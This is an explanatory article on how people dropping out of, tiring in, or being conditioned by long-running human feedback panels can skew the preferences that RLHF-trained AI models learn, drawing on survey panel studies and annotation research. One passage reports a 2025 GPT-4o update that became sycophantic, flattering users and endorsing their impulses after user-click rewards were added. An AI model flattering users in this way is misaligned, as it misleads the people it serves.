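# Selective dropout in long-running human feedback panels and its effect on the values AI models learn

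## What a human feedback panel is and how its answers train a model

A human feedback panel is a group of people who repeatedly judge an AI model's answers so that a developer can use their judgments to train or evaluate the model. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The technique for training a model on these judgments is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became popular because nobody has managed to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can read two answers and say which they prefer.

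Panels can run for months or years, and people drop out. If those who leave would have judged differently from those who stay, the developer trains on the preferences of a narrower group than the one it recruited. Survey researchers have long dealt with the same problem in studies that interview the same people repeatedly. AI developers publish little about who sits on their panels, so most of the evidence on dropout comes from those studies, and applying it to AI is an inference.

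### Who gives the feedback

Continuing feedback comes from paid annotators, from recruited research participants and from users of the finished product.

Annotators are paid to judge a model's answers, either by the developer or by a data company that sells their work to it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), describes a contract of about $500,000 in which buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions and the judgments then arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. Anthropic also uses outside firms. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as reproduced in ConductAtlas's record of company policies, describes partnerships with data platforms whose workers select preferred answers, evaluate safety and try to make the model misbehave. *CharacterFlywheel*, a paper from Meta (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes the work in more detail. It covers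 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger chats. In one set-up, annotators read a stored conversation and judged its last reply. In another, they chatted with the character themselves and judged its replies after every turn.

Recruited research participants are closer to ordinary survey respondents. Researchers can find them through an online survey panel, which Hillygus and Snell (2015), in *Longitudinal Surveys*, define as a group of prescreened people who have said they are willing to take surveys, usually for money. Researchers can ask participants for their own opinions, without giving them rules for what counts as a good answer, and can record their age, country or education. However, Hillygus and Snell warn that people from such panels may have answered related surveys before the first interview of a new study.

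Users give feedback in passing when they click a thumbs-up or a heart, or choose between two answers that the product offers them. According to *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025), users who make this choice in ChatGPT know what they wanted from their own question better than any hired annotator, but nobody controls the quality of their clicks. The usual checks, such as slipping in a question with a known answer or asking the same thing twice, do not work here because the platform does not decide what users ask. Few users click at all. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a "Love" reaction, so the users who give it are a heavily self-selected group.

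An annotator who follows guidelines and a user who taps a heart answer different questions, and it is unclear how well one's feedback can substitute for the other's. Han and colleagues argue that annotators' judgments may miss what everyday users care about. According to Lambert, it is an open question whether the preferences people express at work apply to users, and whether repetitive labelling changes the labeller's own preferences.

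### From a comparison to a trained model

Training starts with records of comparisons, each containing a prompt, two answers and a person's choice between them. Some developers let people grade how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but they often reduce the grade to a plain choice before training. If both answers are wrong, the record shows only which one the person found less bad.

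The developer next fits a reward model, a model that gives any answer a single number as its score. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score. What connects scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and σ, the sigmoid function, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the two scores.

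Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to give the recorded choices the highest possible probability. For each comparison, the developer computes a loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and the training procedure lowers the average loss over the data set. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected answer, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer one point below.

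Suppose 100 people judge the same pair and 70 choose A. The loss is smallest when the predicted probability of choosing A is also 70%, which puts the score difference at ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The scores therefore reproduce the share of judgments in the data that favor A, which may differ from the share of people in the wider world who prefer it. The formula has no term for who made each judgment, so someone who judges 500 pairs counts 500 times as much as someone who judges one.

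A reward model gives each answer a single score, which cannot show where annotators disagreed. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of answers in a set. Training barely changed how often the reward model matched a randomly picked annotator, which started at 59.0% and ended between 58.9% and 60.2%, depending on the training data. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%. Nie and colleagues interpret the gap as noise in the single labels. Some of it surely is, but some may reflect real differences in taste, and a single score cannot separate the two.

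In the last step the language model writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying:

maximise: average reward − β × D(π, π₀)

The term D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model π's probabilities for possible answers have moved from those of its starting point π₀. A large β keeps the model close to where it began, and a small β lets it move further to increase its reward. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and hard optimisation can amplify its errors. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs. Others have the model write several answers and then train it to imitate the one that scores best. Both methods still depend on human judgments, unless another AI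 model does the judging.

A heart or a thumbs-up rates a single answer rather than comparing answers, so training has to use it differently. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to estimate the probability that an answer would receive a heart, which they call a Love reaction. They used a million examples and raised the share with Love reactions from 0.1% to 10%. They then optimised for this Love score together with two reward models, for helpfulness and safety, that they had trained on annotators' judgments. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and the Love score 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Among real users, the rate of Love reactions was 9.7% higher with a Love weight of 0.1 than with a weight of 0, and 28% higher with a weight of 0.3. Reactions to a tiny fraction of messages can therefore noticeably change the answers that all users receive.

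### Why developers keep collecting

A single large round of judgments would be cheaper than a standing panel, but its judgments become outdated. Every new version of a model writes differently, and judgments help most when they concern answers from the current model or a closely related one. Nie and colleagues measured this effect by testing a reward model, whose newest data came from a batch dated September 2024, on later batches, where guessing would be right half the time.

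| Batch tested | Stored conversations | Live chats |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| October 2024 | 57.2% | 50.3% |
| November 2024 | 55.8% | 50.0% |
| December 2024 | 57.5% | 51.3% |

After retraining with the December data included, accuracy on the December batch was 74.2% for stored conversations and 66.9% for live chats. Nie and colleagues attributed the near-random results in live chats to a shift in the data or a harder task. A change in who was annotating could produce a similar drop, and these figures cannot rule it out. The retrained model still scored 74.2% on the September conversations, which is evidence against a wholesale change in annotators' taste. However, a change that appeared only in judgments of new kinds of answers would not affect that score.

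Training on fresh prompts also helps. Nie and colleagues trained the same model once on prompts from its latest users and once on prompts from earlier versions. The fresh prompts produced 10.6% more "engagement depth", their measure of how much active users used the product.

Publicly known practice in 2025 and 2026 combines feedback from different sources. At Meta, trained annotators supplied the main reward for the character model, while predictions of user behaviour, such as whether someone would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up, were used only to help select training examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a series of updates to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, each trained with several reward signals. The April 2025 update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became sycophantic, flattering users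 and endorsing their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI, the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI also uses user feedback when deciding whether to approve a model. It tests candidate models on small groups of users, with thumbs clicks and side-by-side choices among the measures, and the results for this update had looked good.

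AI companies keep much else private. As of September 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose makers had both released all their human preference data and explained how they collected it. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how they balance human judgments against those of other AI models, which now do some of the judging. Figures on how long individual annotators stay, or how those who leave differ from those who remain, are even harder to find.

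### Panels, waves and attrition

In survey research, a longitudinal survey, or panel survey, interviews the same people at two or more points in time. Each round of interviews is called a wave, and in a feedback panel a weekly batch of comparisons can count as one. Attrition is the loss of members after they join, and it is selective when the people who leave differ from those who stay.

Panels can lose many of their members. Hillygus and Snell report that the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American household survey that began in 1968, had lost nearly half of its original members by 1989. The American National Election Studies panel of 2008–2009 lost 36% of its members in less than a year of monthly interviews. These rates do not apply directly to annotators, who may leave because their contract ends or they find a better job, but they show that a panel can change substantially within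 a year.

Selective dropout is judged against a target population, the people whose preferences the developer wants the panel to represent. Some surveys fix this population at the first wave, and others update it at every wave. A chatbot developer faces the same choice, because a panel that matched the product's users two years ago may not match today's users, even if no members have left.

A feedback panel also does not have to track individuals. A vendor can deliver the same number of judgments every week from a changing pool of workers, which leaves no gap in the developer's data. The developer can detect the turnover only if it has a record of who gave each judgment.

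### Three kinds of missing answers

When someone leaves the panel, their remaining judgments are missing, and the damage depends on why they are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases. Here, Y is the judgment, X is everything on record about the person and the task, and R = 1 if the judgment arrives.

Judgments are *missing completely at random* if P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1), meaning that nothing, recorded or unrecorded, predicts which ones are missing. An example is a server fault that deletes a random tenth of a week's comparisons. An analyst who takes the remaining panelists' answers, without adjustment, as the view of the whole panel is relying on this assumption, which Hillygus and Snell call almost always unfounded for panel attrition.

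Judgments are *missing at random* if P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). The name is confusing because absence may still depend on the record. Among people with the same record, though, it does not depend on the judgment. Suppose a vendor cuts its night shift, many night workers leave, and the shift is on file. If those who left would have judged like the night workers who stayed, their judgments are missing at random. The raw average can still be off because night workers are now underrepresented, but the developer has the information to correct it.

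In the remaining case, *missing not at random*, whether a judgment is missing depends on the judgment itself, even among people with identical records. Suppose a new model version flatters its users, and annotators who cannot stand flattery quit. The panel loses the votes they would have cast for blunter answers, and nothing in their records distinguishes them from the annotators who stayed.

Whether judgments count as missing at random or missing not at random depends partly on what the developer has recorded. If earlier waves had included pairs of flattering and blunt answers, the developer might have a record of the dislike, and the same resignations could count as missing at random. The original panel's data cannot show which case applies. Hillygus and Snell point out that statistical models for judgments missing not at random rest on strong assumptions that those data cannot test.

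### Leaving, changing and never joining

Attrition is easy to confuse with two other problems. One is that members may stay but answer differently, because of boredom, practice or a real change of mind. Survey researchers call this panel conditioning when earlier participation caused the change. The other is that some people never join, because they weren't invited, declined or failed a screening test.

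These problems need different remedies. A developer can try to keep people from leaving, and can use the earlier answers of those who do leave to give more weight to similar people who stayed. Reweighting does little for changed answers, because the same people are still on the panel but their judgments have changed. Inattention is one cause of such changes. Cai and Li model a user's chance of choosing A as 1/2 + η(p − 1/2), where p is the share of people who prefer A and η runs from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If p is 70% and attention falls to one half, the user picks A only 60% of the time. Inattention of this kind always pulls the result towards an even split, while selective departure can push it either way. People who never joined left no earlier answers, so the developer has to recruit them or rely on outside information about who they are.

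Selective dropout, changes in the members who stay, and gaps in recruitment can look identical in a panel's results. For example, respondents to the American National Election Studies report voting at inflated rates after elections. Hillygus and Snell list several possible reasons: the earlier interview prompted people to vote, people with no interest in politics dropped out, or such people had never agreed to take part. Similarly, if a feedback panel's votes drift towards longer answers over a year, members who like short answers may have left, or the remaining members may have learned to skim and reward length. If the panel has also taken in new members, its recruiters may have missed people who like short answers.

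## When dropout biases a panel and when it does not

How far selective dropout shifts a panel's average judgment follows from an identity that holds for any panel and any question:

bias of the stayers' mean = share lost × (stayers' mean − leavers' mean)

If a is the share of the panel lost, S the stayers' mean and L the leavers' mean, the whole panel would have averaged (1 − a)S + aL. Using S instead gives a bias of a(S − L).

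Suppose a panel of 1,000 people chooses between a candid answer and a flattering one. Half of them, group A, prefer the candid answer 80% of the time. The other half, group B, prefer it 30% of the time, so the true average is 55%. Over a year, 300 members of group A and 100 members of group B leave.

| | Group A | Group B | Average preference for the candid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 500 | 500 | 55% |
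| Stayers | 200 | 400 | 46.7% |
| Leavers | 300 | 100 | 67.5% |

The panel has lost 40% of its members, so the bias is 0.4 × (46.7 − 67.5), or −8.3 percentage points. The panel used to favor candid answers and now leans towards flattery, although no one on it has changed their mind.

If 300 people had stayed from each group, the panel would have lost the same 40% without bias. If only 100 people had left, all from group A, the stayers would have averaged 52.2%, 2.8 points too low. The dropout rate alone therefore does not show whether a panel is biased, but it does limit how large the bias can be. Losing 10% of a panel cannot move a percentage by more than 10 points, because the stayers' and leavers' averages cannot differ by more than 100 points. With 40% gone and the stayers at 46.7%, the whole panel could have averaged anything from 28%, if the leavers never preferred the candid answer,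 to 68%, if they always did.

A developer can know what share of the panel left and the stayers' mean, but not how the leavers would have judged the latest answers. Researchers estimate those missing judgments from the leavers' earlier ones, an outside survey or a statistical model, and any of these can mislead. The identity also measures distance from the panel as recruited, which may not match the target population. If the recruiters had signed up too many people from group A, losing some of them would have brought the panel closer to that population.

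### Who leaves ordinary panels

The Panel Study of Income Dynamics began in 1968 with about 18,200 people in some 4,800 American families. Fitzgerald, Gottschalk and Moffitt (1996), in *An Analysis of Sample Attrition in Panel Data*, found that 12% had left by the second year and that about 3% of the remaining members left in each later year. By 1989 the panel had lost 51% of its original members. Among those still alive, an estimated 44% had left. The losses were far from random. The figures below describe men who were heads of household and aged 25 to 64 in 1968.

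| Situation in 1968 | Stayed through 1989 | Left by 1989, not known to have died |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 12 years of schooling | 31.5% | 50.8% |
| Average yearly labor income, in 1982 dollars | $21,345 | $17,277 |
| Owned a home | 74.9% | 58.0% |
| Married | 95.8% | 87.1% |
| Black | 6.6% | 11.5% |

Poorer men and the highest earners both left more often than men in the middle. Men also left more often if their earnings had just fallen, their marriage had just ended or they had just moved house. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no such effects of recent changes among women.

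An online panel that interviews people every month resembles a feedback panel more closely than a yearly household survey does. The American National Election Studies panel of 2008–2009 had 21 waves. Hillygus and Snell put its attrition at 36%, but Frankel and Hillygus point out in *Looking Beyond Demographics* that there are dozens of ways to define attrition in such a panel, so the rate depends partly on the definition. They found that, of those who completed the first wave, 32% did not complete the fifth and 30% did not complete the last. The rate fell because the organisers had started offering dropouts $30 or $50 a wave, and some came back. Of those who completed the last wave, 48% had missed at least one earlier wave.

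Their main finding is that people's experience of the survey predicted dropout even after they had allowed for age, race, education and income. People who took three weeks to complete the first wave were 27 percentage points more likely to drop out than those who answered on the first day. Those who had no internet at home and had to use a clumsy television-based device were 16 points more likely to drop out. People who had joined only for the money were 14 points more likely to drop out, as were those who had made a negative comment about the first survey. People with a strong interest in politics were 12 points less likely to drop out than those with little interest, although only ten of the panel's 21 waves included the election study's political questions.

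Frankel and Hillygus also studied the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of social attitudes conducted mostly face to face. In its 2006–2010 panel, people interviewers had rated cooperative were 31 points less likely to leave. That effect is large but accounts for few of the departures, since interviewers rated 97% of the stayers and 93% of the leavers cooperative.

Frankel and Hillygus used the predictors of dropout to estimate how people who left the election panel would have answered the fifth wave. Among the stayers, 37.3% read the news daily, compared with an estimated 31.3% of the leavers. Including the leavers lowered the overall share to 35.3%. The share who were very interested in the primary elections fell from 48.1% to 46.2%, and the share who were very concerned about global warming stayed at 20.0%. These corrections are small, but they account only for differences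 that the chosen predictors reveal. Frankel and Hillygus warn that using so few predictors may have made the leavers look more like the stayers than they were. Among the stayers, women were significantly more interested in the campaign than men, but the difference was no longer significant after the correction.

### Do people with different opinions leave?

Smith and Son (2010), in *An Analysis of Panel Attrition and Panel Change*, looked directly for differences in opinion by comparing which of the 2,000 people interviewed by the General Social Survey in 2006 gave a second interview in 2008 and which did not. About 80% of those still eligible took part again. Of 132 background characteristics, habits and attitudes, 28 differed significantly between the two groups. On those 28, the second wave underrepresented the group more likely to leave by an average of only 1.6 points. The people who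 dropped out tended to be less settled and less involved: renters, unmarried people, non-voters and people who never attended religious services.

Because only a fifth of the panel had left, even a small bias can mean a sizeable gap between stayers and leavers. Dividing a bias of 1.6 points by 0.2 gives a gap of about 8 points. The two largest attitude differences, of 3.2 and 3.6 points, concerned whether the country spent too little on drug rehabilitation and on dealing with drug addiction. People who thought so were more likely to leave, and the same division implies gaps of 16 and 18 points. Smith and Son could not explain this result, and none of the other questions about public spending showed a similar pattern. Some of it may be luck, since about seven of the 132 comparisons would pass the usual 5% test of significance by chance, and the largest of many differences tends to overstate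 the true one.

Smith and Son also tested whether people with extreme views drop out. Extreme liberals and extreme conservatives made up 7.0% of the original sample and 6.8% of those who came back. On abortion, people with the most permissive views were overrepresented by 1.1 points. People who often answered "don't know" were no more likely to leave than others. Staying seems to have depended more on how settled and involved people were than on which side they took.

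The New Zealand Attitudes and Values Study came closer to measuring values themselves. It sends a questionnaire every year to adults initially drawn from the electoral roll. *Demographic and Psychological Predictors of Panel Attrition* (Satherley, Milojev and colleagues, 2015) followed the study's 6,518 original respondents through the first four waves, and 62% of them answered the fourth. It distinguished people who formally withdrew, people who stopped answering, people who answered now and then, and people who answered throughout.

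In the study by Satherley and colleagues, men, younger people, people with less education, and Māori and Asian New Zealanders were more likely to stop answering. Personality and values mattered about as much as these characteristics, even when the analysis took them all into account together. One set of questions measured "self-enhancement", the importance a person attaches to authority, influence and wealth. Each extra point on that scale raised the odds of formally withdrawing, relative to answering throughout, by 16%, and the odds of never answering again by 13%. Each extra point of conscientiousness lowered the odds of never answering again by 18%, and each extra point of honesty and humility, which the study measured as a single trait, lowered them by 9%. Neither patriotism nor altruistic values, such as concern for equality and social justice, made a detectable difference.

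These effects are modest. A 13% increase in the odds raises a 30% chance of leaving to about 33%. Satherley and colleagues did not test whether the departures biased any of the study's results. They suggest that the link with self-enhancement may be weaker in surveys that pay well, so the link is uncertain for paid annotators. But they showed that people with different values can leave at different rates, even when they match on age, education, ethnicity and the other characteristics on file.

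### The dispute over the income panel

The income panel gives the best-known reason to think that heavy, selective loss can be harmless. In 1968, the men who would stay earned about $4,100 more on average than those who would leave, not counting those who died. With nearly half of the men gone, the identity gives an error of about $1,900, or 10% of average income. Yet Fitzgerald and colleagues found that the panel's male household heads in 1989 closely matched those in the Current Population Survey, a large government survey that does not follow people for decades. Average earnings differed by less than $500. Age, race, education, marital status and region were also similar, and the small remaining differences were partly due to the panel's exclusion of people who had immigrated since 1968.

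Their main explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low values to move back towards normal. A person's income in a given year combines a lasting level with temporary good or bad luck. If people are more likely to leave in a bad year, the stayers look better off at first, partly because more of them are having a good one. As their luck fades, so does part of their lead. In simplified form:

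gap after k years = lasting gap + ρ^k × temporary gap

ρ is the share of a temporary difference that survives from one year to the next. Suppose the stayers start $4,000 ahead, half of that gap is lasting and half is temporary, and ρ is 0.8. After ten years, about 11% of the temporary half remains (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11), so the gap has shrunk to roughly $2,200. If half the panel has left, the error is half the gap, so it has fallen from $2,000 to $1,100. It will never fall below $1,000, because half of the original gap is lasting.

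Fitzgerald and colleagues checked this by following the men who were 25 to 40 in 1968 and still in the panel in 1989. In 1968 these men were more educated and more likely to be married than men of the same age in the government survey. Over the next two decades their education rose more slowly and their marriage rate fell faster, so both differences narrowed. Any racial imbalance stayed the same because the men's race did not change.

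The panel also renewed itself by following the children of its original families into their own households. Many of the younger household heads in the 1989 comparison had therefore been children in 1968. On several measures, including education and marriage, this second generation matched the government survey better than the older generation did. Weights that the panel's staff had adjusted for dropout helped a little.

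Fitzgerald and colleagues also argue that most dropout was noise. When they tried to predict who would leave from what people had reported in 1968, their models removed at most about 7% of the uncertainty. They take this as a sign that dropout could not have done much damage, though they add that the damage also depends on how closely the predictors are tied to the outcome. In the example panel, group is closely tied to the outcome because the two groups disagree so strongly. Suppose that 225 members of group A and 375 members of group B had stayed. Knowing someone's group would remove only about 7% of the uncertainty about whether they stayed, by the same measure, but the stayers would average 48.8% instead of 55%. That bias of more than 6 points would turn a majority into a minority.

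The reassuring results from the income panel also concern relationships more than levels. Among male household heads, dropout barely changed the estimated effects of education, age or being Black on earnings. But with education, age, race and region held equal, the full 1968 sample earned about 6% less than the men who would stay. That gap matters little to an economist estimating how much a college degree adds to earnings. A feedback panel, however, is mainly used to measure a level, the share of judgments that favor one answer over another, so stable relationships are less reassuring there.

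*Understanding the Mechanism of Panel Attrition* (Lemay, 2009), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, repeated part of the study thirteen years after it appeared. Lemay used the original computer programs to rebuild the model that predicted dropout among male household heads, and he obtained similar results. He found one coding error that had a visible effect. The category for families with children under six also included families with no children. After the correction, having young children was associated with staying in the panel instead of leaving it. Lemay did not repeat the comparison with the government survey, so his work does not test the claim that the panel remained representative.

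Lemay criticizes how researchers explain dropout. He fitted the same model to every wave up to 2005, always using what people had reported in 1968. In most of the first 20 waves, having a young child in 1968 predicted staying in the panel. After that it no longer predicted whether people stayed, presumably because the children had grown up. Old information about people becomes a poor guide to why they leave now. Lemay argues that the real causes are events between someone's last interview and the one they miss, such as a divorce or a lost job. Fitzgerald and colleagues had included recent events in some of their models, but only events that people had reported at an interview. Panels have no record of what happened to dropouts after their last interview, so Lemay recommends linking panels to outside records.

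He also separates people whom interviewers could not reach from people who refused. Homeowners, for example, were no more willing to take part than others, but they stayed in the panel longer because they were easier to find. A change of address matters little in an online feedback panel, so a larger share of its selective dropout may come from people who no longer want to do the work.

### What AI studies record

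Studies that follow people's interactions with AI over time can also lose many participants. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. The study lost 63% of its participants, a larger share than the income panel lost in two decades.

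Of the 439 people who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. Those who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to have continued (odds ratio 1.95). People who abandon a product also stop providing feedback through their clicks, so if heavy users like different answers from occasional users, the clicks will increasingly reflect the heavy users' taste. Zhang and colleagues did not ask people to judge answers, so their study cannot show whether the two groups' tastes differ.

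In a much smaller study, people left for different reasons. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation*, interviewed staff at Chinese science museums about AI every year from 2023 to 2026. Of the 23 people who started, 19 took part in the last round. Three had moved to careers outside the field and one had withdrawn for family reasons. None of these reasons involves a dislike of AI, but a career move can have several motives, and four people are too few to reveal a pattern.

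Neither group was a feedback panel. Their losses show that the share lost can be large in studies of AI users or small in a committed professional group, but they don't measure how leavers would have judged a model's answers, which is the other half of the identity.

### From incomes to judgments

The reassuring results from ordinary surveys plausibly apply in part to feedback panels. People leave jobs for many reasons unrelated to their taste in chatbot answers, and most attitudes in the General Social Survey showed no detectable bias. But that survey had lost only a fifth of its members after one repeat interview. On the 28 affected measures, people who stayed and people who left differed by about 8 points, which produced a bias of 1.6 points. With the 63% loss seen among Character.AI users, the same gap would have produced a bias of about 5 points. This is only a projection, since the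 gap may change as more people leave.

The reasons for leaving may also differ. Asking about income did not change the incomes of people in the income panel, but annotators spend the working day reading the answers they are asked to judge, and can quit because of them. The election panel is a mild precedent, since the people least interested in politics were more likely to leave a survey that was partly about politics. The link between opinions and leaving could be stronger in a feedback panel, because dislike of a model's style could both affect an annotator's ratings and lead them to quit. None of the studies described here measured whether this happens.

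Regression to the mean would reduce the bias only if the differences between stayers and leavers were temporary. In the example panel, Groups A and B never change their tastes, so the bias of −8.3 points lasts until someone corrects it. Real preferences about AI probably fall somewhere between temporary and permanent. One of the museum workers told Meng and colleagues in 2023 that museums should not adopt AI, and two years later called its contribution to science communication "undeniable". If someone like that had quit a feedback panel in 2023, it would have lost an objection that later faded, but a settled dislike of flattery may last much longer.

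Even temporary differences take time to fade. The income panel closely matched the government survey 21 years after it began, and Fitzgerald and colleagues note that temporary differences in earnings can persist for some time. A developer who trains on each week's or month's judgments uses them before the differences have faded. If the remaining annotators' average later returns to normal, the model will already have learned from the distorted batches.

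The income researchers could also check their panel against government statistics on what Americans earn. No census records how many people prefer a candid answer to a flattering one. Satherley and colleagues make the same point about personality, for which they had no population figures to use in weighting. Without such a benchmark, a feedback panel could drift as far as the example panel did without its developer noticing, because judgments would keep arriving steadily. The income panel is therefore a reasonable guide to annotators who leave because a contract ends or a better job turns up, but a poor guide to those who leave because they dislike what the model writes.

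## Fatigue and changed answers among those who stay

Annotators who are tired or bored with the work may stay on the panel and judge differently.

Fatigue is a loss of attention after sustained work. Late in a shift, an annotator overlooks an invented quotation that they would have caught that morning, but they catch such errors again after a night's sleep. Satisficing means giving an acceptable answer with little effort. To earn more per hour, an annotator paid per comparison might pick the longer answer without reading either one, even when well rested.

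Panel conditioning is the effect of earlier participation on people's answers. Hillygus and Snell separate real changes in people from changes in what they report. An annotator who has checked hundreds of answers for invented sources may come to care more about accuracy, which is a real change. Another may learn that choosing "much better" opens a box asking for reasons, and start choosing "slightly better" to avoid it, even though their opinion hasn't changed.

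Drift in standards means that a person judges the same answer differently over time. An annotator who uses better chatbots at home may call an answer good in January and poor in June. Conditioning can cause drift, but so can experiences outside the panel.

### Which errors average out

Collecting more judgments removes some of these errors. Suppose half of all people prefer answer A, and each annotator's lapses are independent and as likely to favor A as B. With n judgments, the measured share is

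measured share = true share + shared shift + random error

and the random error is typically about √(0.25/n). That is 5 percentage points with 100 judgments and half a point with 10,000. But if fatigue makes everyone 3 points more likely to choose A because it is longer, the result settles at 53%. Further judgments from the same tired panel only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

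Independent lapses can also weaken a measured preference. When random clicking pulls the preference towards an even split, as in Cai and Li's model, the same answer still wins, but more data will not restore the preference's strength.

The design of a task can shift everyone's answers in the same direction. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They marked 46.6% of the tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first, and 39.3% when it came second. Hiring more people to fill in the same form would not have removed this difference.

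If an annotator becomes stricter with every answer by the same amount, comparisons between two answers aren't affected, because both scores fall equally and the Bradley–Terry probability stays the same. Ratings of single answers, such as a thumbs-up or a harm score, can still shift. Comparisons can shift too if the change affects some answers more than others, as when tired people start rewarding length.

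### Signs of fatigue in annotation work

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues studied three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After training on 65 tweets, the students worked through seven batches of 500 between March and May. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

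The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. Runs of five or more became more common, mainly for two of the students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on "autopilot". But the change in the average is weak evidence of this. If the tweets came in random order, a student who used the three main labels in the proportions of the finished data set would average about 1.6 labels per run without any fatigue. A batch with more neutral tweets would raise that figure.

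Working faster does not seem to have caused the disagreement. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the largest speed-up came while agreement was still high. The students also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on the others.

Timing was the best predictor of agreement between the students. When all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, their agreement was 0.98. When more than a day separated the first label from the last, it was 0.65. The later batches coincided with tests and end-of-term work, and the students spread them over more days, so it is hard to separate the effect of the time gap from that of fatigue or a busy schedule. The students could not see one another's labels, but those working at the same moment may have talked, which would raise agreement without improving the labels.

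Unlike falling agreement, a task with known answers can show who has become less accurate. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, examined CIFAR-10H, a data set in which 2,571 online workers each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories, such as cat, ship and truck. Between the first and second hundred pictures, the accuracy of 18 workers fell by more than 10 percentage points. Nine of them had passed the attention checks mixed in with the pictures. If every worker had stayed at roughly the average accuracy of 95%, chance alone would have produced only one or two falls of that size.

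The individual curves had different shapes:

- One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply.
- Another fell to about 15% correct between roughly the 100th and 120th pictures, then recovered fully.
- A third improved at first and stayed near perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered.

Other workers stayed accurate on the same pictures, so harder pictures do not explain the drops.

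Severe lapses were rare, at 0.7% of workers, but sorting 200 pictures is a short job compared with months of annotation. Unlike sorting pictures, choosing between two chatbot answers also usually involves no correct choice. A developer can show an annotator the same pair again, but a different choice could mean fatigue, a changed opinion or no firm opinion.

### How repeated surveys change answers

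*Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (Amaya, Hatley and Lau, 2021) reports a randomised experiment on conditioning in the American Trends Panel, an online panel run by the Pew Research Center whose members take about two surveys a month. In November 2019 the whole panel answered questions about news. Pew then asked 1,000 randomly chosen members nothing more about news until August 2020, and invited the other 10,855 to six more surveys on the subject in the meantime.

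In August 2020, 57% of the members who had rarely been asked said they followed government and current affairs most of the time, compared with 50% of those who had been asked often. The researchers randomly assigned members to the two groups and weighted the results for dropout, so the repeated questions are the most likely cause of the gap.

Amaya and colleagues nevertheless concluded that conditioning adds no significant error to the panel's results. They had treated a rise in political interest as the sign of harm, because questions about the news might make people follow it more, and they found no such rise. They think that members who had been asked often gave more honest answers, because people who trust a pollster have less reason to exaggerate. They acknowledge that repeated surveys could instead have caused the 7-point drop by tiring members, who then rushed through the questions.

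It is uncertain how far this result applies to feedback panels. According to Hillygus and Snell, conditioning has little effect on attitudes but a strong effect on political knowledge, and it is more common when interviews are a month or less apart. Annotators judge similar material every day, and part of their job is to spot factual errors, which depends on knowledge. They may also have more reason to choose answers that save them work. Amaya and colleagues point out that members of Pew's panel can rarely shorten a survey through their choice of answers. An annotation tool that requires a written reason after every strong preference would give annotators an incentive to report weaker ones.

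### The rater state hypothesis

Stressful work might shift many annotators' preferences in the same direction at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that strain changes which answers people prefer, and that training passes the change on to the model. They define a rater's state as the person's current mood, attention and ability to regulate their emotions. They suggest that people under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort over answers that move on to practical advice.

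Their model treats the data as a mixture of judgments made in an ordinary state and in a strained one:

p̄ = (1 − f) p₀ + f (p₀ + δ) = p₀ + f δ

Here p₀ is the chance that someone in an ordinary state prefers the comforting answer, δ is the change that strain causes, and f is the fraction of judgments made under strain. If 20% of judgments come from strained raters and strain adds 15 percentage points, the overall preference for the comforting answer rises by 3 points. An even split becomes 53% to 47%, and a reward model that fits this pair exactly will score the comforting answer 0.12 higher than the other. The shift can depend on the prompt. It might be close to zero for a question about tax law and large for a message from someone who is grieving, so an average over all prompts could hide the large shifts.

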